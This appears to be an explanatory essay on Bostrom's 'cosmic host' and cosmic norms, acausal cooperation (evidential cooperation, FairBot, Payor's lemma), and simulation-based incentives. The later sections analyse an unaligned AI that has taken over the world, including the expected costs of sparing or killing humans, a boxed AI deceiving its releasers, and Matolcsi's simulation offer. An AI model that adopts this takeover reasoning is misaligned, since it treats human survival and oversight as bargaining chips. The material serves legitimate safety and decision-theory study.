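Bostrom gives no overall probability. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, available as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he also declined to give a probability for the simulation hypothesis, though he said his estimate might have risen slightly over the years.

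These grounds make it plausible that other advanced beings exist somewhere, but they are weaker evidence that anyone's preferences dominate. A trillion civilizations that never meet and want unrelated things might together fit the definition of a host without sharing a single preference. Bostrom considers a range of possibilities, from a unified host to one like this or one whose members are in open conflict.

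A host would not necessarily control everything. Some regions may be physically out of its reach, and a simulator might hold back because interfering would spoil the purpose of the simulation. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but who might refuse, out of respect for the child's autonomy, to use a serum that would guarantee that choice.

A host could care about a region it doesn't control, either for the region's own sake or because of what other members will do. For example, one civilization might want humans to act in a certain way because a second civilization predicts how humans act and treats the first one accordingly. The host might also influence the region by doing things in its own territory that matter to agents there, depending on how it predicts those agents will behave. Whether this gives the agents a reason to comply is a question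 for decision theory. A more ordinary possibility is that the region is out of reach only for now. A young civilization might later meet an older one, or build a superintelligence that joins the host.

### Shared values or coordination

Cosmic norms would be something like human norms, which range from the rules of a social club to the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom suggests two kinds of explanation for how cosmic norms might arise.

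In one family of explanations, members of the cosmic host come to have mostly the same preferences because similar factors shape their development. Sufficiently enlightened minds might necessarily arrive at the same values, or at least strongly tend to. Societies with AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves might come to share values even if they start far apart. Or nearly all failures across many civilizations to give AIs the intended goals might produce AIs with the same unintended goal.

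These are all claims that values converge. They resemble a looser version of the Convergence thesis, which Armstrong thought very unlikely, extended to superintelligences that humans did not design. The suggestion about enlightened minds is the old claim, so the gaps in the moral-truth argument affect it too. The suggestion about advanced societies is hard to test. Bostrom says the limited convergence so far is weak evidence against it, because technology will profoundly change the conditions in which people live. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that technology and further reflection could also make values diverge.

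The suggestion about failed AIs doesn't depend on the existence of moral truth, since many civilizations could make the same mistake. Language models' preferences may be converging because their training data overlaps, but civilizations in different galaxies don't share training data. They might still share training methods or competitive pressures, though nobody knows whether these would be enough to produce convergence.

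In the other family of explanations, norms arise when agents with different preferences coordinate. Agents that meet may develop norms much as humans do, while those that can't meet may predict one another's choices and adjust their own accordingly. Even enemies can want the same rule, as when Bostrom imagines two countries at war that both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. A paperclip maximizer and an AI that calculates pi could likewise favor a rule against attacking each other.

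The paper therefore contains both an argument that values converge and an argument that conduct can converge even if values don't. The cosmic-norm argument is new if the norms exist because agents with different goals coordinate, but if they exist only because all advanced minds end up wanting the same things, it is the old claim that values converge, applied to more civilizations.

The two explanations can also be combined. Suppose most civilizations come to value honesty for its own sake and punish liars. A newly built paperclip maximizer would then have a reason to be honest even if it did not value honesty. This kind of argument assumes that the existing members of the host converged on shared values, but not that the newcomer will adopt them.

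### Norms and domination

A norm needs several agents who each expect the others to comply and who respond when someone does not. A rule that holds only because a much stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is a form of domination. Two neighbors who keep the noise down at night are following a norm. A prisoner who returns to his cell on time may only be obeying the guards. A simulator that deletes any civilization it dislikes would be dominating the people inside its simulation, whatever it told them about cosmic norms. Bostrom defines the host as whoever has the preferences that dominate, which allows for both norms and domination.

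Which of the two outcomes occurs may depend on how the rules come about. A March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what can we say about the cosmic host*, distinguishes three routes, which it calls contact norms, influence bargaining and acausal coordination, and argues that they would produce different kinds of norms. All three are forms of coordination that do not require the parties to start with the same values.

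Contact is the most familiar route to shared norms, since civilizations that meet can trade, negotiate or fight. But the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take about 5 million years to arrive. Civilizations that far apart could not easily renegotiate, so they would have to settle on lasting policies early. They could also verify what happens at a shared border much more easily than what happens deep inside each other's territory. Norms that come from contact might therefore cover trade and borders, and leave each civilization free to treat its own inhabitants as it likes. If one side is far stronger, contact may lead to conquest instead.

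A civilization can also influence a region without taking it over, as great powers on Earth have done with weaker states. This makes sense if influence takes fewer resources than conquest. The weaker party gets some say because its cooperation is valuable, but the terms will probably favor the stronger one.

In acausal coordination, civilizations that never interact choose policies by reasoning about how the others reason. None of them can invade another, which rules out the simplest kind of domination, but one could still threaten to do something in its own territory that another would hate. This route to cosmic norms requires civilizations to be alike enough to predict each other, which is demanding for minds with separate origins.

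### Higher morality

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) gives an account of what norms are and how they relate to morality. Bostrom told Greenberg, in an interview carried by The Cognitive Revolution, that it was "not a proper paper" and more like thinking notes. He treats morality, law and custom as broadly the same kind of thing, since all of them regulate conduct. People learn to predict which acts will make others angry, and groups come to agree, often without saying so, on which acts deserve a sanction. Powerful and prestigious members have more say in what the group agrees on.

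On this account, a society's moral norms are the rules that describe how people would react if their attitudes were slightly more informed and consistent. These rules can differ from the ones people would state and from how they actually react. Suppose villagers blame a woman for poisoning a well that a dead animal fouled. She has not broken a norm, because they would drop the accusation if they knew the facts. The correction has to be slight because she could realistically show them the animal, but what they would think after a million years of reflection would not help her.

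Bostrom conjectures that norms are nested, because communities are. For example, a professional society has its own norms and exists within a civilization that has others. The norms of the cosmic host, which he calls higher morality, would be at the top. They could be the product of far more reflection than human norms are, since the host probably has superintelligence and has had plenty of time to think. The host might also live up to its ideals much better than humans live up to theirs.

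He suggests five ways the host could coordinate on such norms. Civilizations might care about the disapproval of others, or might meet physically. Uncertainty about who is simulating whom might link them. A supernatural level of reality might control the levels below it. Finally, civilizations might coordinate through decision theory, without contact.

The top level could matter even to an agent that only the local level can affect. Bostrom gives the example of a worker whose fate depends on a junior manager, who answers to a senior manager. The worker has to pay attention to the junior manager, but knowing what the senior manager wants also helps, because that affects how the junior manager will react. A dissenter could also be right according to higher morality even if her community would still condemn her after reflecting a little.

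Cosmic norms of this kind depend on what the members of the host think and want, so they are not moral truths in the realist's sense. But they are still facts that an agent could be wrong about, and this partly repairs a weakness in the moral-truth argument, which is that a paperclip maximizer may have no practical reason to learn whether suffering is bad. If other powerful agents can affect something the maximizer cares about, it has an excellent reason to learn what they will punish.

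The notes explain less fully why a larger community's norms should have more authority than a smaller one's. A village that forbids slavery is not mistaken just because the surrounding empire allows it. Bostrom could reply that the empire would also forbid slavery after enough reflection. But if the powerful have more say in forming norms, reflection that starts from those norms may preserve their advantage.

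Bostrom himself asks whether his account leaves the weak at the mercy of the strong. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, because some powerful agents are altruistic or because one elite faction needs popular support against another. He adds that words like "wrong" may refer permanently to whatever our actual norms condemn. In that case, cruelty to the powerless would be wrong even in a world that had adopted the norm "might makes right". But this would not protect a weak civilization from a host with a different concept of wrongness.

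Bostrom also guesses at what the cosmic norms require. He suggests that people should avoid harming things that the host probably cares about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, and be modest. He writes that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house is to cooperate with "the great unknown". These guesses are reasonable if the host is friendly, but they would be poor advice if its members had all converged on valuing something like paperclips.

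### Reasons to respect cosmic norms

An agent can have prudential reasons, which concern its own interests, to follow a rule that a tyrant imposes as well as one that all parties accept. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, as when people behind a "veil of ignorance" choose fair rules because they do not know what position they will occupy. A civilization that later learns its position might lose those reasons.

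He also gives three kinds of moral reasons. The constitutive kind relies on the idea that cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. On this view, asking why it is wrong to violate them is like asking why it is illegal to break the law. This kind of reason is only as strong as the account of higher morality behind it.

Derivative reasons come from moral principles that people already accept, such as respect for others' wishes. Bostrom imagines a traveler sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveler may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it by force. A guest may have reason to follow odd house rules, and a new immigrant may have reason to obey a mildly harmful law even if nobody would notice a violation.

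In each of these cases, however, the person has entered a place that others already share. Humans living in a remote part of the universe have not done this, and a civilization that can never see Earth is more like someone on another train than a fellow passenger. That civilization might still care what happens here, but people do not usually let strangers make decisions for them just because the strangers have strong preferences. The analogy works better for simulators, who in a sense own the place where humans live, and for a superintelligence that expects to expand into space where others already live.

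Epistemic reasons apply if morality is more independent of what anyone wants or agrees to. Bostrom argues that members of the host would then be better judges of moral truth than humans, since they know far more than humans about nearly everything else. He sees no reason to expect a single species with a peculiar evolutionary history to be more reliable than the average member of the host. This argument has some force, but skill in physics does not guarantee moral insight. A host of paperclip maximizers would know a great deal and might have no interest in ethics.

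Without a message from the host, people can only guess what it thinks by doing their own moral thinking. Bostrom suggests that it could still help to imagine how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings who evolved differently. He also suggests keeping resources and options in reserve until humanity knows more. Waiting works only if the later civilization is willing to follow cosmic norms, which is less certain if the reasons to follow them are moral than if they are prudential.

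### Would the host want humans to build superintelligence?

Bostrom concludes from these reasons that humans should aim to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects cosmic norms and cooperates broadly. It might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes. It might also have some influence over the norms, but could not decide how much. The cosmic order might give each civilization one vote, give more votes to earlier or more powerful civilizations, or allot votes per joule of energy. Bostrom thinks humans should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to them.

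He also argues that the host may want superintelligence to exist here. Humans know little about cosmic norms, often lack the motivation to follow them, and have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and the reasons to comply, and far more able to act on them. So a host that cares about this region but can't reach it directly might gain a great deal of influence if humans built a superintelligence. If the superintelligence fully shared the host's aims, the risk to the host would be small, because the superintelligence would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it to.

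The argument depends on what kind of superintelligence people are likely to build. Bostrom says the host may want a superintelligence only if it expects the region to be better with one than without one, and may not want a quarrelsome one. This condition matters because the usual worry about the paperclip maximizer is that it would be a very bad neighbor.

He tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A six-month global ban carries more of this risk than a six-month pause by a developer with a year's lead that wants to check its safety mechanisms. The developer would have to resume before its competitors caught up, but a global ban could become permanent if opposition to AI hardened and the agencies enforcing the ban gained power. If a delay does not carry this risk, the host may prefer that people first solve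 the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its designers intend.

Even this preference depends on which AIs make up the host. Bostrom considers a host whose members are mostly products of failed alignment. If such failures lead to several competing goals that each demand vast resources, the host may want humans to succeed at alignment, because human values are easier to satisfy. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, so a superintelligence with human values should accept a modest share. But if failures nearly always lead to the same goal, the host would already have that goal and might prefer that humans fail too.

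## How agents that never interact could have reason to cooperate

Civilizations that can never reach each other can't reward or punish one another in any ordinary way. Norms might still hold among them if each one's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such evidence is a reason to act, and they often use the prisoner's dilemma to argue about it.

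### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two copies of the same program run in sealed rooms and never meet. Each aims only to make money for itself, and each can pay $10 to give the other $30. They choose once, at the same time. If both pay, each gains $20. If neither pays, nothing changes. If only one pays, it loses $10 and the other gains $30.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Paying doesn't affect what happens in the other room, so it costs $10 and brings nothing back, whatever the other program does. A causal agent therefore keeps its money, as does its copy, and both miss out on $20.

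Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, taking into account what the act indicates about similar agents. The two programs run the same code on the same input, so each can be sure that if it pays, the other will too. Paying is therefore the better news, and both programs end up $20 ahead. According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), evidential and causal agents both want the best distribution over outcomes, but the causal agent holds fixed whatever is outside its control. Here that includes the other program's choice.

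Functional decision theory also leads to cooperation. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a computation and asks what would happen if that output were different. The output would then change everywhere the computation runs, including in the other room. This is clear enough for exact copies but less so for near-copies, because the theory has no clear formalization, as Nguyen and Aldred (2024) point out in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, such as how strong its own position is. Nguyen and Aldred think this strengthens the case for cooperation, since agents that set such facts aside are in more similar situations.

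Causal decision theory has many academic defenders, and they have an answer to the complaint that agents who follow it end up poorer. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. In one version both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of that theory, holds that the rational choice is still to take both boxes, because this guarantees an extra $1,000. On this view, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million because they were lucky enough to face a predictor that rewards irrational people.

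In a section of Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ, Sylvester Kollin describes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that is harder to answer in this way. Bob has written down a proposition about the past, namely that the world was already in a state that would lead you to choose Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way, and nobody can change the past, so Ahmed argues that a causal agent must take it. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. A commenter on the FAQ replies that a causal agent could take Bet 2, because taking it causes the proposition to be true. That requires an unusual notion of causation, since the proposition is about the past.

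### How strong the evidence has to be

A near-copy might choose differently, and an agent with another goal is more different still. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can give up 10 paperclips to help a distant AI that calculates digits of pi, and that AI can do something for the maximizer that is worth 30 paperclips. Let c be the cost of cooperating and b the benefit of the other's cooperation, both in paperclips. If the maximizer cooperates, it can expect

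P(other cooperates given that I do) × b − c.

If it does not cooperate, it can expect

P(other cooperates given that I do not) × b.

An evidential agent therefore cooperates when

[P(other cooperates given that I do) − P(other cooperates given that I do not)] × b > c.

With b = 30 and c = 10, the maximizer cooperates only if the difference between the two probabilities is more than one third. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, cooperating brings an expected 14 paperclips and refusing brings 9, so it cooperates. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, cooperating brings 8 and refusing brings 12, so it refuses.

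A high chance that the other agent will cooperate does not by itself give the maximizer reason to cooperate. If that chance were 0.95 given that the maximizer cooperates and 0.9 given that it refuses, the maximizer would do better to refuse, since it would probably receive the other's help anyway. A causal agent always refuses, because it assigns the same probability to the other's cooperation whether it is considering cooperating or refusing.

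Newcomb's problem fits the same formula, with b = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, so the difference only has to exceed 0.001. That is why Soares (2022) says in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an agent should take one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

The pi calculator can run the same test in digits of pi. Neither agent has to decide how many digits a paperclip is worth.

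The probabilities are hard to know. Two copies of a program have an obvious reason to choose alike, but it is much less obvious that machines from separate planets do, and it is an open question whether they would use the same decision theory. An agent may also learn little from its own choice if it already knows a lot about how similar agents behave. If the maximizer had watched a thousand similar AIs face this decision, its own choice would hardly change its estimate.

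### Where the gains come from

The difference between two probabilities can't be more than 1, so cooperation is worthwhile only if b is larger than c. Agents whose goals are linear in resources, meaning that they value the billionth paperclip or digit as much as the first, can still gain from trade if their regions suit different purposes.

Suppose the maximizer's region has little iron but is good for computing, so the resources that would make 10 paperclips there could instead calculate 30 digits of pi. The pi calculator's region is rich in iron, and the resources that would calculate 10 digits there could instead make 30 paperclips. If each agent uses these resources for the other's goal, the maximizer gains 20 paperclips and the pi calculator gains 20 digits. Because both goals are linear, the exchange remains worth repeating as long as the rates stay the same. The maximizer could end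 up filling its region with computers and making no paperclips there, trusting that an agent it will never observe is making them elsewhere.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) states that gains are possible whenever agents differ in how much of one goal they must give up to achieve more of another. If the resources for 10 paperclips could calculate exactly 10 digits in both regions, b would equal c and there would be nothing to gain.

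Diminishing returns can produce such a difference even between regions that are equally suited to everything. In an example Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's goal gains one point for every unit either of them spends on it. Bob's goal gains √(2r) points when one of them spends r units on it, so the first units each person spends add more than later ones. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 points and Bob about 3.16. If each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob does better even though his goal receives only 3.7 units in total, compared with the 5 he would have spent on it alone.

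### Many agents in a large universe

Caspar Oesterheld combined this reasoning with the idea that the universe is very large. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), he argues that people who care about what happens in distant civilizations can cooperate with some of their inhabitants, because taking those inhabitants' values into account makes it more likely that they do the same in return. The idea is now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL).

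Having many agents changes how much a paperclip maximizer should expect to lose by cooperating, as well as how much it should expect to gain. If its choice is evidence about what distant pi calculators will do, it is probably stronger evidence about what distant paperclip maximizers will do. So when it cooperates, it should expect more of those maximizers to cooperate too, each giving up 10 paperclips. If it wants paperclips everywhere, those losses matter to it as much as its own.

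Suppose there are a million other maximizers and a million pi calculators, and each agent's cooperation has the same cost and benefit as before. If the maximizer cooperates, the probability of cooperation rises by 0.003 for each other maximizer and by 0.002 for each pi calculator. It should then expect to lose 30,000 paperclips from the other maximizers' cooperation and gain 60,000 from the pi calculators'. The 10 paperclips it gives up itself hardly matter, so it should cooperate. But if the probability rose by only 0.0005 for each pi calculator, the expected gain would be 15,000 paperclips, and it should refuse.

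In a large universe, an agent can have reason to cooperate even if its choice is only very weak evidence about what each other agent will choose. If there are equal numbers of agents with each of the two goals, it has reason to cooperate when the evidence about agents with the other goal is at least a third as strong as the evidence about agents with its own goal. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that ratio.

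The result also depends on which agents exist. Treutlein's general condition gives more weight to the kinds of agent that the one deciding believes are more common. If the maximizer were certain that everyone else also wanted paperclips, it would have nobody to trade with. In one of Treutlein's models, which uses square-root returns like Bob's, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each side assigns to the other. Halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains, because each side gives less and receives less.

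Cooperation can be indirect, with one agent benefiting a second, which benefits a third, which benefits the first. The maximizer therefore doesn't need to find the particular civilization that can make paperclips for it, though it does need to care about paperclips in places it can never reach. In a comment on their introduction to the subject, *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred agree that ECL matters much less to someone who cares little about distant events.

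Agents that decide to cooperate still have to choose a compromise. Treutlein proves that, with evidential reasoning, any outcome that is better for everyone than acting alone can be an equilibrium. To choose among these outcomes without communicating, the agents would need a focal point, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains and which produced the split between Alice and Bob. It follows from a few simple axioms, so distant agents might find it too. Treutlein adds that literature searches turn up more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, but acknowledges that Nash's fame may have contributed to the difference.

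The Nash solution also has problems. It depends on what each party would get without an agreement, which is hard to define when nobody has bargained. It can also be unstable, because some parties may do better by forming a smaller group, for example one that excludes members that receive help and give none. Finally, Treutlein's model has a finite number of agents, though Treutlein thinks an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL. The results may extend to that case, but nobody has solved the problem of how to count gains and losses among infinitely many agents.

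Even people who take ECL seriously don't conclude that they should put distant civilizations first. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) argues that ECL is a reason to give more weight to what other humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs want for the universe as a whole. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* tentatively estimates that cooperation with evolved aliens multiplies the importance of such interventions by perhaps 1.5 to 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of work on ECL that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

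### Acausal trade and conditional commitments

Two agents might also cooperate because each can predict the other. According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade* page, two agents in an acausal trade each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate and have no direct evidence that the other exists. Each agent helps only those it predicts would help it, whereas in ECL an agent can simply adopt a policy of helping others and expect help because they are similar to it.

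A conditional policy can give agents that are not alike reason to cooperate. Suppose the pi calculator cooperates if and only if it predicts that the maximizer will, and its prediction is right with probability a, whatever the maximizer does. The pi calculator then cooperates with probability a if the maximizer cooperates and 1 − a if it doesn't, a difference of 2a − 1. With b = 30 and c = 10, the maximizer has reason to cooperate if the pi calculator's predictions are right more than two thirds of the time.

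Treutlein sees "no principled distinction" between evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and acausal trade. In ECL, an agent working out what its choice indicates about a similar but not identical agent has to think about how the other reasons, and the other may be thinking about the first agent in turn. But Treutlein expects acausal trade to be feasible only for superhuman AIs, while humans might manage ECL.

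Conditional policies seem to lead to an infinite regress. If the maximizer and the pi calculator each simulate the other to see what it will do, neither simulation ever finishes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this by replacing simulation with proof. They study programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest conditional cooperator cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two versions that do the same thing but have different code will defect against each other. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

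Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although it may seem that each would wait for the other forever, or that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true. It follows that if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and this conditional can itself be proved. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a sufficiently strong formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The system therefore proves "A and B", so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates too.

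Neither program has to run the other, and the two can be written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that FairBots with limited resources also cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

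Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, gives a simpler route that also works for groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Let □x mean that the group can prove x, and let ⊢ mean that what follows has a proof. The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Andrew Critch explains it in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). The statement □x → x says that if the group can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Critch calls a group like this trustworthy. The assumption of the lemma is that everyone will cooperate if the group can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof then goes as follows:

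1. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, since the "then" part of the definition is true.
2. So if the group can prove that everyone cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if it can prove that it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if the group can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. In other words, the group is trustworthy.
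5. The group can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that it is trustworthy.
6. By the assumption again, everyone cooperates.

This proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by establishing Löb's theorem, according to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, Payor's lemma may also have a version for uncertain beliefs, which Löb's theorem lacks. Such a version would be useful because distant agents could never be certain about each other.

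These results show that the circularity of "I will cooperate if you will" need not stop two agents from acting. But the programs are given each other's source code, which civilizations that never interact can't exchange. They would have to work out from general principles which agents probably exist and what those agents would do.

### Parties with nothing to offer

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since FairBot could defect against such a program and lose nothing. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The cooperation condition also favors defecting in that case. An unconditional cooperator helps with probability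 1 whatever the other agent does, so cooperating doesn't make its help any more likely, and no benefit is large enough to justify it.

A party that can't help at all is in the same position. Soares wrote the 2022 essay because people kept suggesting that a paperclip maximizer with the right decision theory would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies. He argues that such an agent cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, and that if people build it and let it go, it gains nothing by sparing them.

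People who still have the AI locked up could trade its release for half the universe only if their decision depends on what the AI would really do afterward. Suppose they study its code, guess that there is a 50% chance it would keep the bargain, and release it because a quarter of the universe in expectation sounds good. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and that AI would get twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. Soares adds that anyone able to verify such a complicated promise could more easily build an AI that treats people well without one. Checking a mind might sometimes be easier than building one, but these people would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

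Distant agents that care about humans could give the maximizer a reason to spare humanity by making paperclips in return. Soares accepts that this is possible, but he doubts that they would trade for half of the reachable universe, because the same resources could produce more flourishing in places where a friendly AI is already in charge. He is also skeptical that humans could bargain for a single star system. To refuse, the AI would have to be extremely confident that their decision to release it hadn't depended on its later conduct. Soares estimates that it would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, or odds of roughly 40 billion trillion to one, and thinks that a superintelligence willing to spend a star's worth of resources on the question could get it.

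One commenter objects that Soares spends most of the essay on half the universe, when the serious argument is about a share between a millionth and a trillionth. The objection is partly persuasive, because with a share that small, even a slight chance of getting something in return could make sparing humans worthwhile. Soares himself allows that aliens with plenty of matter might trade some of it for a few species. The commenter warns, though, that an AI willing to devote so little to humans might still kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict or in a race against other AIs.

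Another commenter suggests that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, there may be branches where humanity solved alignment, and the people there could make paperclips in exchange for the survival of people here. Soares replies that they would have trouble working out which of many possible AIs had killed the people in other branches, and that each AI would want something different. He thinks the trade might secure an asteroid in many places. He also says that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. A third commenter strongly disagrees and would take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people over a 1% chance of anything at all. People with preferences like that might give up much of their own universe to save people in another. But the humans whom the AI spares would then take no part in the bargain, and their survival would depend on how much someone else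 cares about them.

One commenter hopes that a complete updateless theory would have agents reason from a point at which they did not yet know which agent they were. A paperclip maximizer that reasoned this way might treat humans well because, for all it knew at that point, it could have been one of them. The commenter admits that the idea could be crazy. The maximizer would have to set aside even the knowledge that it wants paperclips, and it has no obvious reason to do so, because it would expect to end up with fewer paperclips.

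## Rewards and penalties from possible simulators

A causal decision theorist has no reason to cooperate with agents it can't affect, but an AI's acts do affect anyone who is simulating it. An AI that has just taken over the world might be in a simulation. If it is, the simulators can watch what it does and then reward it, punish it or switch it off. The AI doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, but because these responses would be ordinary effects of its acts, a causal agent can treat this like any other uncertainty. It can work out what an act would lead to in each case and weight the results by how likely each case is.

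Some of the AIs people build may well reason causally. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organization, argues that AIs that seek reward within a training episode probably would. An AI that gave up reward in one episode to cooperate with itself in others would score lower in that episode, so training would tend to remove the habit.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for the case where an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and tries to behave as the simulators would want. The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted a version on a message board. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Turchin addressed an unfriendly AI directly and gave it selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity, including that a simulation might be testing its benevolence.

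### What a reward could buy

Suppose the paperclip maximizer has taken over and is deciding whether to spare humans. Let p be the probability that it is in a simulation whose owners reward AIs for sparing humans. Let R be the reward, as a share of the paperclips that a real takeover would yield, and let f be the share it would lose by sparing humans in reality. If it is in the simulation and kills everyone, it gets nothing. It therefore spares humans if

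pR > (1 − p)f.

With p = 0.01 and R = one millionth, the left side, the expected reward, is one hundred-millionth. If sparing humans means giving up a billionth of the universe, the expected reward is about ten times the expected loss, and the maximizer complies. If the simulators want it to give humans half the universe, the expected loss is about 50 million times the expected reward, and it refuses. The most it would give up is about one hundred-millionth of the universe.

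An AI might have to give up less than that to keep humans alive. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing them would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing them may come from delay. The fastest way to build an industrial base could make Earth uninhabitable, and galaxies move permanently out of reach while the AI waits. According to figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are also expanding toward Earth, the loss could be as high as one part in a hundred million, which is almost exactly the most the maximizer would give up. The same commenter thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

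An AI would sacrifice much more by showing restraint during the takeover itself. If avoiding a certain weapon would save a city but raise the chance of a failed takeover by one in a million, the AI's expected loss is about a hundred times too large for the simulators' rewards to justify. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists compensation from outsiders as a reason an AI might keep humans alive, but warns that takeover plans that kill many people might work better. Rewards from simulators might therefore persuade a paperclip maximizer to make small concessions, such as leaving the survivors alone, but not large ones, such as giving up power.

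### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024) makes the most detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In this scenario, humanity solves alignment, spreads through a large part of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies about to build a powerful AI. The simulations are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators check whether it prevents other dangerous AIs from arising, leaves the humans unharmed, and alters its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all three, they give it 10 planets in the real universe. Otherwise, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

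An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it expects successful civilizations to run many of them, it should think it is probably in one. By complying, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if it is simulated. The figure of 10 is only an illustration, and Matolcsi would offer far more to an AI that cared about delay.

Penalties would enter the calculation the same way as rewards. If the simulators also took away something worth L from an AI that killed humans, the left side would become p(R + L). Matolcsi rejects threats, mainly on moral grounds but also because a smart AI might refuse to give in to them. He even wants to offer the server to AIs that refuse, so that they too are better off for having existed.

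The number of simulations turns out not to matter to an ideal paperclip maximizer. Suppose humans solve alignment in a fraction q of civilizations like ours, and an unaligned AI takes over in the rest. Each successful civilization runs N simulations and pays r in each. For an AI that gives equal weight to every situation it might be in, the ratio of p to 1 − p is qN to 1 − q, so the condition for sparing humans becomes

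qNr > (1 − q)f.

N and r appear only as a product, the total reward. A million simulations that give 10 planets each have the same effect as one that gives 10 million. Soares, whose skepticism about such bargains prompted Matolcsi's post, makes this point in the comments and describes the scheme as a trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. Matolcsi agrees that this holds for ideal maximizers but suspects that the first AI to take over may not be one. A less consistent agent might respond more to a high chance of being in a simulation than to a small chance of an enormous reward.

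Under the formula, if humans succeed in one civilization out of ten and sparing them takes a billionth of available resources, each successful civilization has to give up a total of just over nine billionths of its resources. If humans succeed in one out of a thousand, it has to give up about a millionth.

### How often humans would have to win

Soares doubts that successful civilizations are common enough. He considers branches of reality under the many-worlds interpretation. Someone who puts humanity's chances of survival at 50% may only be unsure which outcome is already settled, in which case humans might survive in nearly all branches or in almost none. If survival would have taken 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the survivors could not obtain a single star for everyone else even by trading away their whole universe.

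Matolcsi replies that the offer doesn't have to come from branches that split off recently, since any civilization similar enough to think of it would do. Soares argues that the further back the split, the more survivors there are, but the more lost populations they have to rescue and the less they care about ours in particular.

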